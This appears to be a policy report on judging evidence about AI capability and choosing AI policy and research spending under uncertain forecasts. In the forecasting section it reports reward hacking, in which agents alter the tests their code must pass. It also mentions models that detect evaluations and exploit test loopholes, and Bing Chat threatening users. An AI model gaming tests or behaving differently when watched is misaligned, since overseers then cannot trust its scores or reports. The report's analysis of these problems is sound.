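Anyone with a computer can check some AI-written mathematical proofs. The checker for Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and a Lean version of the proof followed a day later. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) covers the release of both versions. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is a famous problem about how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

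This result clearly passes the comparison with existing methods, because specialists had worked on the problem for 35 years without solving it. The models could not have copied the answer, since nobody had one. Outsiders also do not have to trust OpenAI, although someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement means what mathematicians intended.

AI has also produced proofs about ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's Claude model wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. An earlier proof for one operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. The two efforts are not directly comparable, because many of the new proofs cover narrower properties, such as the absence of memory errors on inputs up to a set size.

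A famous proof by AI shows what AI can do at its best, but not how often it succeeds, because developers have little reason to publish every failed attempt. Mathematics also suits AI training unusually well, because a computer can check millions of attempted proofs, while there is no automatic way to check a housing policy.

### Research tasks and judgement

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, exam

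ines how the company's own researchers use its agents on less tidy work. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimated that agents finished 46 per cent without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports. Estimated success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that delivers a model's answers to users.

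These are a company's estimates of its own product, and they depend on which tasks researchers give the agents. If researchers learn to assign only the tasks agents do well, the share rises even when the agents haven't improved. The share understates the improvement if researchers start assigning more ambitious tasks.

Agents do much worse at real work inside companies than their test scores suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of task that agents complete at 80 per cent reliability inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from tests. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam also calculates that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. METR had already cautioned that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole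 result than when automatic checks test it. A time horizon of one week therefore does not mean that a manager can leave an agent alone with a week's worth of work.

Judgement is a particular weakness of AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR still saw some progress, rating newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

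Models did worse at judging safety research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. The margin of error is about ten percentage points, so 60 per cent is hard to distinguish from guessing. In November, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reported a rerun with three newer models, two of which scored near chance and one below it. Improvement in mathematics had not carried over to this task.

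Outsiders also have limited access to some of the most important evidence. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a set of benchmarks had been improving 1.9 times as fast since that month. METR thought AI was probably responsible for much of the gain but had no decisive evidence of the cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the details could help competitors, is plausible, but an official should give the assessment less weight than a proof in Lean because nobody else can repeat it.

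### Cost and use

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen sharply. Matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in November 2022 and seven cents in October 2024, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. The pattern continued in November 2026, when Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, found that Meta's Muse Ember scored 36 on its index, against 44 for the larger Muse Wonder, but cost about a fiftieth as much per task.

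A low price per attempt does not guarantee a low cost per finished task, because people have to check the work and some attempts fail:

cost per finished task = (price per attempt + cost of checking) / success rate

Amazon's new Ergo model passed 65 per cent of tasks on the company's own coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 per cent at ten times the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Suppose an attempt costs $1 with Ergo and $10 with Opus. Counting failed attempts, a finished task costs about $1.50 with Ergo and $11.80 with Opus if nobody checks the work. If a person spends $30 worth of time checking each attempt, the costs rise to $47.70 and $47.10, making Opus slightly cheaper. Falling AI prices therefore help most where checking is quick.

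Total spending can rise even as prices fall. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, which would come to about $550,000 over 230 working days. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, but few public agencies could afford that much AI for each employee.

More than a billion people use AI, and most of them started without a grant or a partner organisation. But many use free versions, and developers may be selling below cost. If so, investors are subsidising AI use as grants subsidised blockchain pilots, and some use would stop if the money ran out. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit this risk. For example, a company that had downloaded Ergo, an open-weight model, could keep using it even if Amazon stopped supporting it.

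### The case that AI is another blockchain

A sceptic can accept that AI works, as blockchain did. The hashes in Georgia's land registry did exactly what the engineers said they would, but the registry could have managed without them. On this view, AI's proofs and test scores are likewise impressive but have little to do with what most organisations need.

The results above give several reasons to be sceptical. AI does best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and most valuable work is not like that. Much of the evidence about real work comes from companies that sell AI and can withhold the details. Fear of missing out could explain some of AI's widespread use, as it did for blockchain. If AI were transforming work, output per hour should be rising faster. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) shows that productivity growth in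 the year to the third quarter of 2026 was at the low end of its range for the past two years.

Blockchain was easier to replace than AI is. A government that gave up its blockchain could usually move to a database and keep the same service, as Groningen did. No older program can draft text or write software, so a government that stopped using AI for those tasks would often have to go back to paying people for the extra hours. AI also improved on independent measures year after year, while blockchain's limits on speed and privacy remained. Individuals also took up AI on their own, which is hard to attribute to official enthusiasm.

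The productivity figure is a more serious point, but it may be too soon for AI to show up in it. If workers who account for 30 per cent of all hours worked use AI for a tenth of their time, and it shortens that work by a quarter, the saving is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.75 per cent of all hours. Spread over three years, this would add about a quarter of a percentage point to annual productivity growth, too little to distinguish from normal fluctuations. Computers also took time to affect measured productivity. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and US productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s.

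Advocates can abuse the argument that a technology needs more time, because it excuses any disappointment. Blockchain's supporters used it too. Advocates should therefore name a date and a figure. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy might, for example, predict that US productivity will grow by an average of at least 3 per cent a year from 2027 to 2030, and accept a lower result as evidence against the claim.

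On balance, sceptics are wrong to doubt AI's capability, but they have good reason to question how much and how quickly it will change ordinary work.

### Three claims that people confuse

Arguments about whether AI is "hype" often mix three claims that need different evidence: that the capability is real, that it will spread through the economy, and that today's AI companies are worth their price.

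Measured tasks and proofs leave little doubt that AI can do a great deal of difficult work in mathematics and software, but they also show clear weaknesses elsewhere.

Whether AI spreads through the economy depends on what organisations do with it. The relevant evidence is routine use, the full cost of a finished task and, eventually, productivity. Organisations can take many years to change their procedures, even when everyone agrees that a technology works. So far, the evidence on use is favourable, but the evidence on output is inconclusive.

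A company's value depends on its future profits, but the gains from a lasting technology may go to its rivals or customers instead. Britain's railways lasted, but many people who bought railway shares during the boom of the 1840s lost heavily. The internet lasted too, although the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares fell by more than three-quarters between 2000 and 2002. Anthropic's recent stock market flotation, which Newsroom America called a blockbuster, shows little beyond investors' optimism.

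A crash in AI shares would be weak evidence that the technology is useless, because shares can fall when AI gets cheaper. If Ergo can do much of a rival's work for a tenth of the price, more organisations can afford AI, but the rival will find it harder to earn the profits its investors expect.

### How far to move the forecast

The earlier example had 86 technologies with a poor record of pilots, of which 14 lasted and 72 faded, so the forecast stood at 16 per cent. Suppose that half of the technologies that last go on to show steady gains on independently measured tasks, and only 5 per cent of those that fade do so. The evidence is then ten times likelier for a lasting technology. It would appear in seven of the 14 that lasted and in 3.6 of the 72 that faded:

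probability of lasting = 7 / (7 + 3.6) ≈ 66 per cent

One strong piece of evidence thus outweighs many failed pilots. The ratio of ten is an assumption, because nobody has compiled such results for a large set of past technologies. A ratio of three would give 37 per cent, and a ratio of 30, 85 per cent. An official who finds AI's results in mathematics and software convincing could reasonably use a high ratio for the claim that the capability will last and a much lower one for the claim that it will transform the economy.

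Treating the six tests as independent evidence would overstate the case, as would treating every failed pilot that way. Better models score higher, need fewer attempts and attract more users, so passing several tests may reflect a single improvement. If each test had a likelihood ratio of three and the official multiplied them, the forecast would rise from 16 to more than 99 per cent.

Gaming of tests weakens the evidence further. An AI agent sometimes satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, for example by changing the test that its code has to pass. Researchers call this reward hacking. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged that at least 16 per cent of the runs scored as successes were illegitimate. A recorded success rate of 50 per cent would then mean a true rate of 42 per cent or lower. Developers can also inflate a score by training a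 model on questions very similar to those in the test.

Gaming can badly damage a forecast. If it let 25 per cent of the fading technologies show apparent gains, instead of 5 per cent, the evidence would appear in 18 of the 72, and the forecast would rise only to 28 per cent. Officials can protect themselves by using tasks that developers have not seen and by paying people to read a sample of the successes. METR does the latter, flagging suspicious runs by computer and by hand before several reviewers decide whether to count them.

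In this example, failing a test is weaker evidence than passing it, because half of the lasting technologies fail it too. Failure would lower the forecast from 16 to about 9 per cent. Neural networks, the method behind today's AI, would have failed several of these tests in the late 1990s, when simpler methods often matched or beat them and few organisations could afford enough computing power to train large ones. An official who applied the tests then should have spent little on neural networks but kept checking their progress.

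## Choosing AI policy and research priorities when the forecast may be wrong

A government can often choose well without knowing exactly how likely an event is, because it only needs to know whether the probability is high enough to make preparing worthwhile. Some AI measures are worthwhile even if that probability is only a few per cent, so people with very different forecasts should support them. For others, the probability must be at least about 50 per cent, so the choice depends on whose forecast is right.

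### When preparing is worth the cost

Suppose a city can strengthen its flood barrier for €1 million, and the stronger barrier would prevent €20 million of damage in a flood. The work is worth paying for if the probability of a flood, multiplied by 20, is more than 1:

prepare if probability > cost of preparing / loss avoided

Here the threshold is 1/20, or 5 per cent. An engineer who puts the chance of a flood at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 40 per cent should both support building the barrier, because both estimates are above the threshold. The loss in the formula includes only what preparing would avoid. If the barrier would hold in just half of floods, the avoided loss averages €10 million and the threshold rises to 10 per cent.

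This rule can justify almost anything if the assumed loss is large enough. A €1 million measure against a €20 billion loss passes if the probability is at least one in 20,000, and nobody can tell one in 20,000 from one in two million. In 2018 an official could have defended nearly any blockchain pilot by citing the loss from missing the next internet. Officials who cite an enormous loss should therefore have to explain how the measure would prevent it and whether the measure could cause a similarly large one. A ban on powerful AI might avert a disaster, or it might delay a cure for a common disease, and the rule gives no useful answer when both losses are huge and speculative.

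The simple rule also leaves out the harm that a bad policy does when the event never happens. Adding that harm gives:

prepare if probability > (cost + harm) / (loss avoided + harm)

With a cost of 1, an avoided loss of 20 and a harm of 4, the threshold is 5/24, or about 21 per cent, roughly four times the earlier threshold. If the harm is as large as the avoided loss, the threshold is above 50 per cent.

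Some measures are useful even if the forecast is wrong, and that benefit offsets their cost. For example, if a ministry hires an engineer for €100,000 a year and the engineer prevents €100,000 a year in bad software purchases, the hire pays for itself even if the forecast event never happens.

A government can also lower the threshold by making a policy easy to undo. Suppose the harm of 4 builds up evenly over ten years. If a ministry notices the mistake and repeals the rule after two years, the harm is only 0.8, and the threshold falls from 21 to 9 per cent. But a rule that ends too soon may not be in force when the event comes, which also reduces the avoided loss.

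### Acting too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, argued that a government can change the course of a new technology fairly easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built their work around the technology, and change is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that this knowledge comes late because an early technology is still changing, and its effects appear only once firms put it into products and many people use them.

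Collingridge favored decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to reverse. For example, a city can end a one-year trial of driverless taxis on ten streets much more easily than it can undo rebuilding its roads for them.

Blockchain never became hard to remove from public services, as Groningen found when it switched to a database. But crypto-assets became entrenched, and customers had lost billions before the EU's main rules applied.

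The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), said that it might be too late to reduce the risk at all after a sudden leap in capability.

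Some knowledge about AI goes out of date before the technology matures, whereas Collingridge assumed that knowledge would improve as a technology matured. Bengio and colleagues published their report in February 2026 using research from before December 2025, so it was already out of date when AI models began proving major conjectures in autumn 2026.

### Whether to wait for evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several people who favour waiting for more evidence before regulating AI, and argues against them. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are not meaningful, because there are no past data to check them against. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants regulators to first establish what risks AI adds to those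 of ordinary software. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for an approach based on empirical evidence when he vetoed a bill on advanced AI models in 2024. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors take the milder position that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before it justifies a "highly committal" policy.

The EU's unused requirements for currencies like Facebook's Libra give this side some support.

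Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased and that waiting will not correct the bias. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, patched Bing Chat after it threatened some users in 2023 but never published a report on the cause. Gradual harms to society are harder to measure than a model's test scores. A record of safe use can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before it was lost in 1986. They add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries spent decades asking for more evidence.

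The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks, because people remember it for warnings that turned out to be right. A fair reference class would also include warnings that came to nothing. The point about disclosure is much stronger, because if the companies hold the evidence, a government that waits may still not have it in five years.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, while process rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register a model or report their safety tests. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is substantive and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because they produce information.

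They list 15 process measures, including incident reports, whistleblower protection and outside risk assessments. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine, and the UK and the United States one each.

The risk of unnecessary paperwork is larger than Casper and colleagues suggest when they call it "practically negligible". A registration scheme can turn into a licensing scheme if firms have to wait for an answer, and some applicants for New York's BitLicense waited more than three years. A government can avoid this by letting developers go ahead as soon as they file the documents.

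### The EU AI Act's changing timetable

In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act, a general law on AI. National governments and the European Parliament then had to add a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The final Act, published in 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams.

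Most of the requirements for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026, and companies could show compliance by following technical standards, which the Commission had requested in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard.

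Lawmakers responded by moving the dates. The change received final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Requirements for AI used for purposes such as recruitment will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the EU's changes more cosmetic than real and thinks they have only postponed the problem. The delay is defensible, because a company can't follow a standard that does not exist. But if the requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, as Raposo believes, they will still be too demanding in 2027.

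The same amendment added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The European Commission's summary of the law, *AI Act*, gives December 2026 as the start date. Lawmakers could act quickly because the harm was already happening, so they did not have to forecast anything, and the ban did not depend on the missing standards.

### Comparing the measures

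The ratings below are judgements, and a badly designed version of any measure would score worse.

| Measure | Cost | Ease of reversal | Dependence on a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff and testing bodies | Low | Fairly easy | Low |
| Incident reporting | Low | Easy | Low |
| Technology-neutral rules | Low to moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Limits tied to computing power | Low for registration, high for a cap | Easy to repeal, but lost research time does not come back | Low for registration, high for a cap |
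| Procurement programmes | High | Hard once staff and data depend on one supplier | High |
| Triggers with end dates | Low until the trigger is met | Easy | Moderate |

**Technical staff** are useful under any forecast, because governments always have to judge suppliers' claims. In 2017, a few engineers could have told many ministries that they needed only a database, not a blockchain. The main difficulty is keeping them when companies pay far more. Testing bodies face a further problem, since Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Certifying a model as safe on the basis of such tests could leave the public worse informed, so testing bodies should publish what they measured and avoid general assurances.

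Incident reporting gives governments evidence they would otherwise lack. Companies have a reason to avoid writing down their problems, because a court can use the documents against them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning engineers of this risk. A legal duty to report changes that incentive, provided the penalty for hiding an incident is worse than the consequences of admitting it. The number of reports is a poor measure of danger, since it may double because more companies started to comply rather than because AI became more dangerous.

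A technology-neutral rule still works if the government was wrong about which technology would matter. For example, a law against discrimination in hiring applies whether a manager or a program rejects the applicant. Such laws may still fall short because, as the European Commission points out, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so a rejected applicant may be unable to prove discrimination. A narrow duty to keep records of automated decisions would help without a separate law for each kind of AI. Most of the crypto-asset rules that governed activities are still in force, although they were not fully neutral.

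Computing power is a convenient basis for a rule because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. The EU AI Act places extra obligations on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, unless they can show that the model does not pose the risks concerned. This threshold is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take an eighth of that in three years, far below the threshold. Bengio and colleagues also find that recent gains have come increasingly from refining models after their initial training and from using more computing power when they answer. A training threshold does not count the computing power used to answer.

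Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for registration, where a mistake means some extra paperwork. A mistaken cap on training could do more harm, by holding back useful models for years while a more efficient and more dangerous one stays under the limit.

Large procurement programmes depend most on the forecast. A government that never buys AI gets none of its benefits, but prices have been falling fast, so a department that signs a ten-year contract now will probably overpay for most of its term. Short contracts, a right to take the data elsewhere and tenders open to any technology reduce the risk, though suppliers charge more for a contract that may end early.

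### Triggers and end dates

A trigger is a measurable event, named in advance, that brings a policy into force or ends it. It has to specify the test, the score, the body that runs the test and what happens next, so a minister's statement that the government will regulate AI agents "when they become powerful enough" would not qualify.

The trigger level has to allow for the time it takes to respond. METR's time horizon, for example, has been growing about sevenfold a year. An agency that needs a year to hire staff and write procedures should therefore set its trigger at about a seventh of the time horizon at which it wants to be ready.

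Companies already use triggers. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and such frameworks often promise extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability. The weakness is that the company usually chooses the trigger and judges whether it has been reached. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes the alternative of requiring developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. This is better suited to harms that might arrive without warning, but it relies heavily on tests, and models may detect when they are being tested.

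Tests also become outdated. A trigger set at 20 hours on METR's earlier set of tasks would have depended on a number that METR itself considered unreliable. A well-written trigger includes a fallback, such as a compulsory review if no accepted measurement exists for six months.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the AI Act's high-risk requirements should apply a set time after it confirmed that standards or similar guidance were available, with a final date in case they never were. Lawmakers chose fixed dates for the new timetable instead. Companies can plan more easily around a fixed date, and the Commission cannot delay the rules by withholding its confirmation. But lawmakers will have to amend the Act again if the standards are still missing in December 2027.

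An end date makes a rule lapse unless lawmakers renew it. This protects the public from rules like Malta's certification scheme, which hardly anyone used. It also gives industry a regular chance to lobby, and a useful rule may lapse because parliament was busy. End dates therefore suit measures that rest on a doubtful forecast, such as a cap on computing power, but are a poor fit for rules against fraud, because nobody expects fraud to stop.

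### Forecasts that differ by a decade

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier that year, Patel would have predicted that this would take at least most of a decade. The forecast changed mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024, AI failed most problems in a school competition, but it has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions with a $1 million reward, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research suits AI even better than mathematics does, because AI developers mostly want recipes that work and can test each one by experiment, whereas mathematicians want new concepts, which models rarely supply.

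Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is much more doubtful that better AI could keep speeding up AI research without more computer chips, so that years of progress fit into months. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation that Patel hosted two weeks later, Erdil gave this a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, put the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

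Other forecasts fall outside or between these positions. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one-in-three chance that AI capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that models will become superhuman at the engineering behind large AI systems without becoming dramatically different in nature. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answered critics, including one who used AI at work every day and had seen nothing like the progress Patel described.

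These forecasts cannot be averaged because they concern different events and dates, and none deserves great confidence. Patel's forecast moved by several years in about three months, which suggests that another surprise could move it again in either direction.

A ministry can instead compare each measure's threshold with the range of forecasts. Erdil's 10 per cent and Kokotajlo's 50 per cent are both high enough to justify a measure with a threshold of 5 per cent, such as hiring a few engineers. If a pause in AI development did 10 units of harm in any case, did another 30 if it was unnecessary, and avoided a loss of 100 if it was needed, its threshold would be 40/130, or 31 per cent, and only Kokotajlo's forecast would justify it. Erdil does think it is too early to pause, although both agree that governments need a plan.

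Officials should also consider the possibility that AI's performance stops improving. Chatham House, a London research institute, recommends that they state the assumptions behind a policy and ask what its consequences would be in that case. A body that tests AI systems would still have plenty of existing ones to examine, but a ministry that had stopped training caseworkers because it expected AI to replace them would be short of staff for years.

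### What research to fund

Public money for AI research can pay for applications, such as a program that reads medical scans, or for work on measuring AI and making it safer. Companies already spend heavily on applications they can sell, and a publicly funded one may go out of date quickly. A department that paid for a tool to summarise documents in 2021 would have found by 2023 that a general chatbot could do the same work. The argument for publicly funding applications is stronger where there is little profit, as with rare diseases or languages with few speakers.

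Measurement is valuable because it can change a decision. Suppose a government thinks an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening. Preparing costs 4 and would avoid a loss of 20, so the expected cost is 4 whether it prepares or not. Now suppose researchers develop a test that gives a warning in 80 per cent of cases where the event is coming and a false alarm in 10 per cent of cases where it is not. If the government prepares only after a warning, the expected cost has two parts:

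- preparing after true and false alarms: (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) × 4 = 0.96
- losses when the test misses the event: 0.2 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.80

The total is 1.76, so the test is worth up to 2.24, more than half the cost of preparing. If the event had only a 1 per cent chance, the test would be worth nothing, because even after a warning the probability would be about 7 per cent, well below the 20 per cent threshold, and the government would ignore the warning.

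*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers from many countries agree, asks governments to require leading developers to report information that researchers can use. The request is sound, even though researchers have an interest in more research. A public evaluation programme needs access to the most advanced models as much as it needs money, because without that access it would mostly study old ones.

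Safety research is harder to value, because nobody knows how much a given project reduces the chance of a disaster. It also overlaps with applied research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both safety and the product, so companies will fund that work themselves. Public funders can do more good by supporting work that companies have little reason to publish, such as finding faults in the companies' own safeguards.

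### What blockchain research left behind

In 2018 the European Commission said that EU research programmes could spend up to €340 million by 2020 on projects that might use blockchain. Nobody seems to have published a full account of what this produced. Most public-sector pilots from the period probably ended, but some of the wider research lasted.

The US Department of Homeland Security paid small firms to develop digital identity tools for use with blockchains. Some of that work contributed to international web standards for digital credentials and identifiers, published in 2019 and 2022, which can both work without a blockchain.

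Public funders in the United States, Israel and Europe also supported research behind Zerocash, a 2014 design for private digital payments. It used zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove a statement is true without revealing anything else. The same technique can show that someone is over 18 without disclosing a date of birth. Computer scientists invented these proofs in the 1980s, but interest in crypto-assets helped make them fast enough for ordinary use.

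The central banks published the results of their experiments, including negative ones. These examples are among the better-known successes, so they are little evidence about the average grant. Still, each was useful to people who never adopted a blockchain. For each proposal, an AI funder could ask what would still be useful if the application failed.

### Reviewing AI research budgets

Chatham House proposes that governments assess an AI application before funding it, including through research grants. Assessors would ask whether a method without AI could solve the problem with less risk, and whether the expected benefit depends on a future technical breakthrough. Both questions make sense for an application in a tax office, but the second would exclude many of the basic research projects most worth funding.

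For applications and evaluation, a funder could use the following procedure:

1. The applicant names the result expected, the best existing alternative, the measure and the date.
2. The funder pays in stages, with a review every year.
3. Somebody outside the project checks the result.
4. Funding stops if the project misses its mark at two reviews in a row.
5. The team publishes the result either way, and three years later the funder asks a random sample of teams whether anyone still uses their work.

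Allowing a project one missed target prevents many good projects from being closed by mistake. Suppose a good project has a 10 per cent chance of missing its target at any review through bad luck. If a single miss ended the funding, 27 per cent of good projects would close within three reviews. If it took two misses in a row, about 2 per cent would. The drawback is that some bad projects would get an extra year of funding.

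The standard for judging a project should depend on the project's purpose. A tool for caseworkers might have to cut the full cost of handling a case by 20 per cent compared with the best alternative. Funding for a test of AI might stop once the leading models all score above 95 per cent, because the test no longer distinguishes between them. Safety methods should have to work on models released after the methods were developed.

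Any such procedure would probably have ended funding for neural networks in the 1990s. To protect against this, a funder could reserve perhaps 10 per cent of the budget for long-term research, which it would not grade each year and would judge only by whether other researchers find the results correct and useful.

### A worked decision for a ministry

An employment ministry has €10 million to spend on AI in 2027 and 2028. It wants to prepare for the possibility that, within three years, AI will do most expert desk work as well as people. Its advisers disagree about how likely this is, so it uses a range of 10 to 50 per cent, roughly from Erdil's lower figure to Kokotajlo's. The amounts in the table are illustrative and in millions of euros. "Harm" means harm to anyone if the event does not happen.

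| Option | Cost | Harm | Loss avoided | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a plan for rapid change, with triggers | 0.3 | 0 | 10 | 3% |
| Hire a small technical team | 2 | 0 | 40 | 5% |
| Require reports of serious AI incidents in recruitment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15 | 6% |
| License every employer that uses AI in recruitment | 3 | 20 | 40 | 38% |
| Buy AI agents for all caseworkers now | 8 | 6 | 25 | 45% |

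The plan, the team and the incident reports are justified even at a probability of 10 per cent, so the ministry funds them at once for €2.8 million. Licensing and the large purchase are justified only near the top of the range. Even an adviser who puts the probability at 50 per cent should advise against making the large purchase yet. At that probability, licensing has an expected net benefit of €7 million, compared with €1.5 million for the purchase, so licensing should be funded first. After paying for licensing and the three cheaper options, the ministry would have €4.2 million left, which is too little for the purchase.

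The ministry therefore spends €1.2 million on a trial in two offices, after a tender open to suppliers with or without AI. It holds the remaining €6 million in reserve and publishes these conditions:

- **Wider purchase.** Reviewers who do not know which decisions came from AI check 200 cases every quarter. The ministry expands the trial if AI gets at least 95 per cent right in two quarters running and the full cost per case, including checking, is at least 20 per cent below the present cost.
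- **Licensing.** The ministry drafts a bill now but introduces it only if investigators confirm ten serious cases in a year that existing discrimination law could not put right.
- **End date.** The trial stops and any unspent reserve returns to the treasury on 31 December 2028, unless the minister publishes reasons for an extension.

The estimate most likely to change the decision is the loss that licensing would avoid. If that loss were €100 million instead of €40 million, the threshold would fall from 38 to 19 per cent, and even someone at the upper end of Erdil's range could support a licence. The technical team should check this estimate first.
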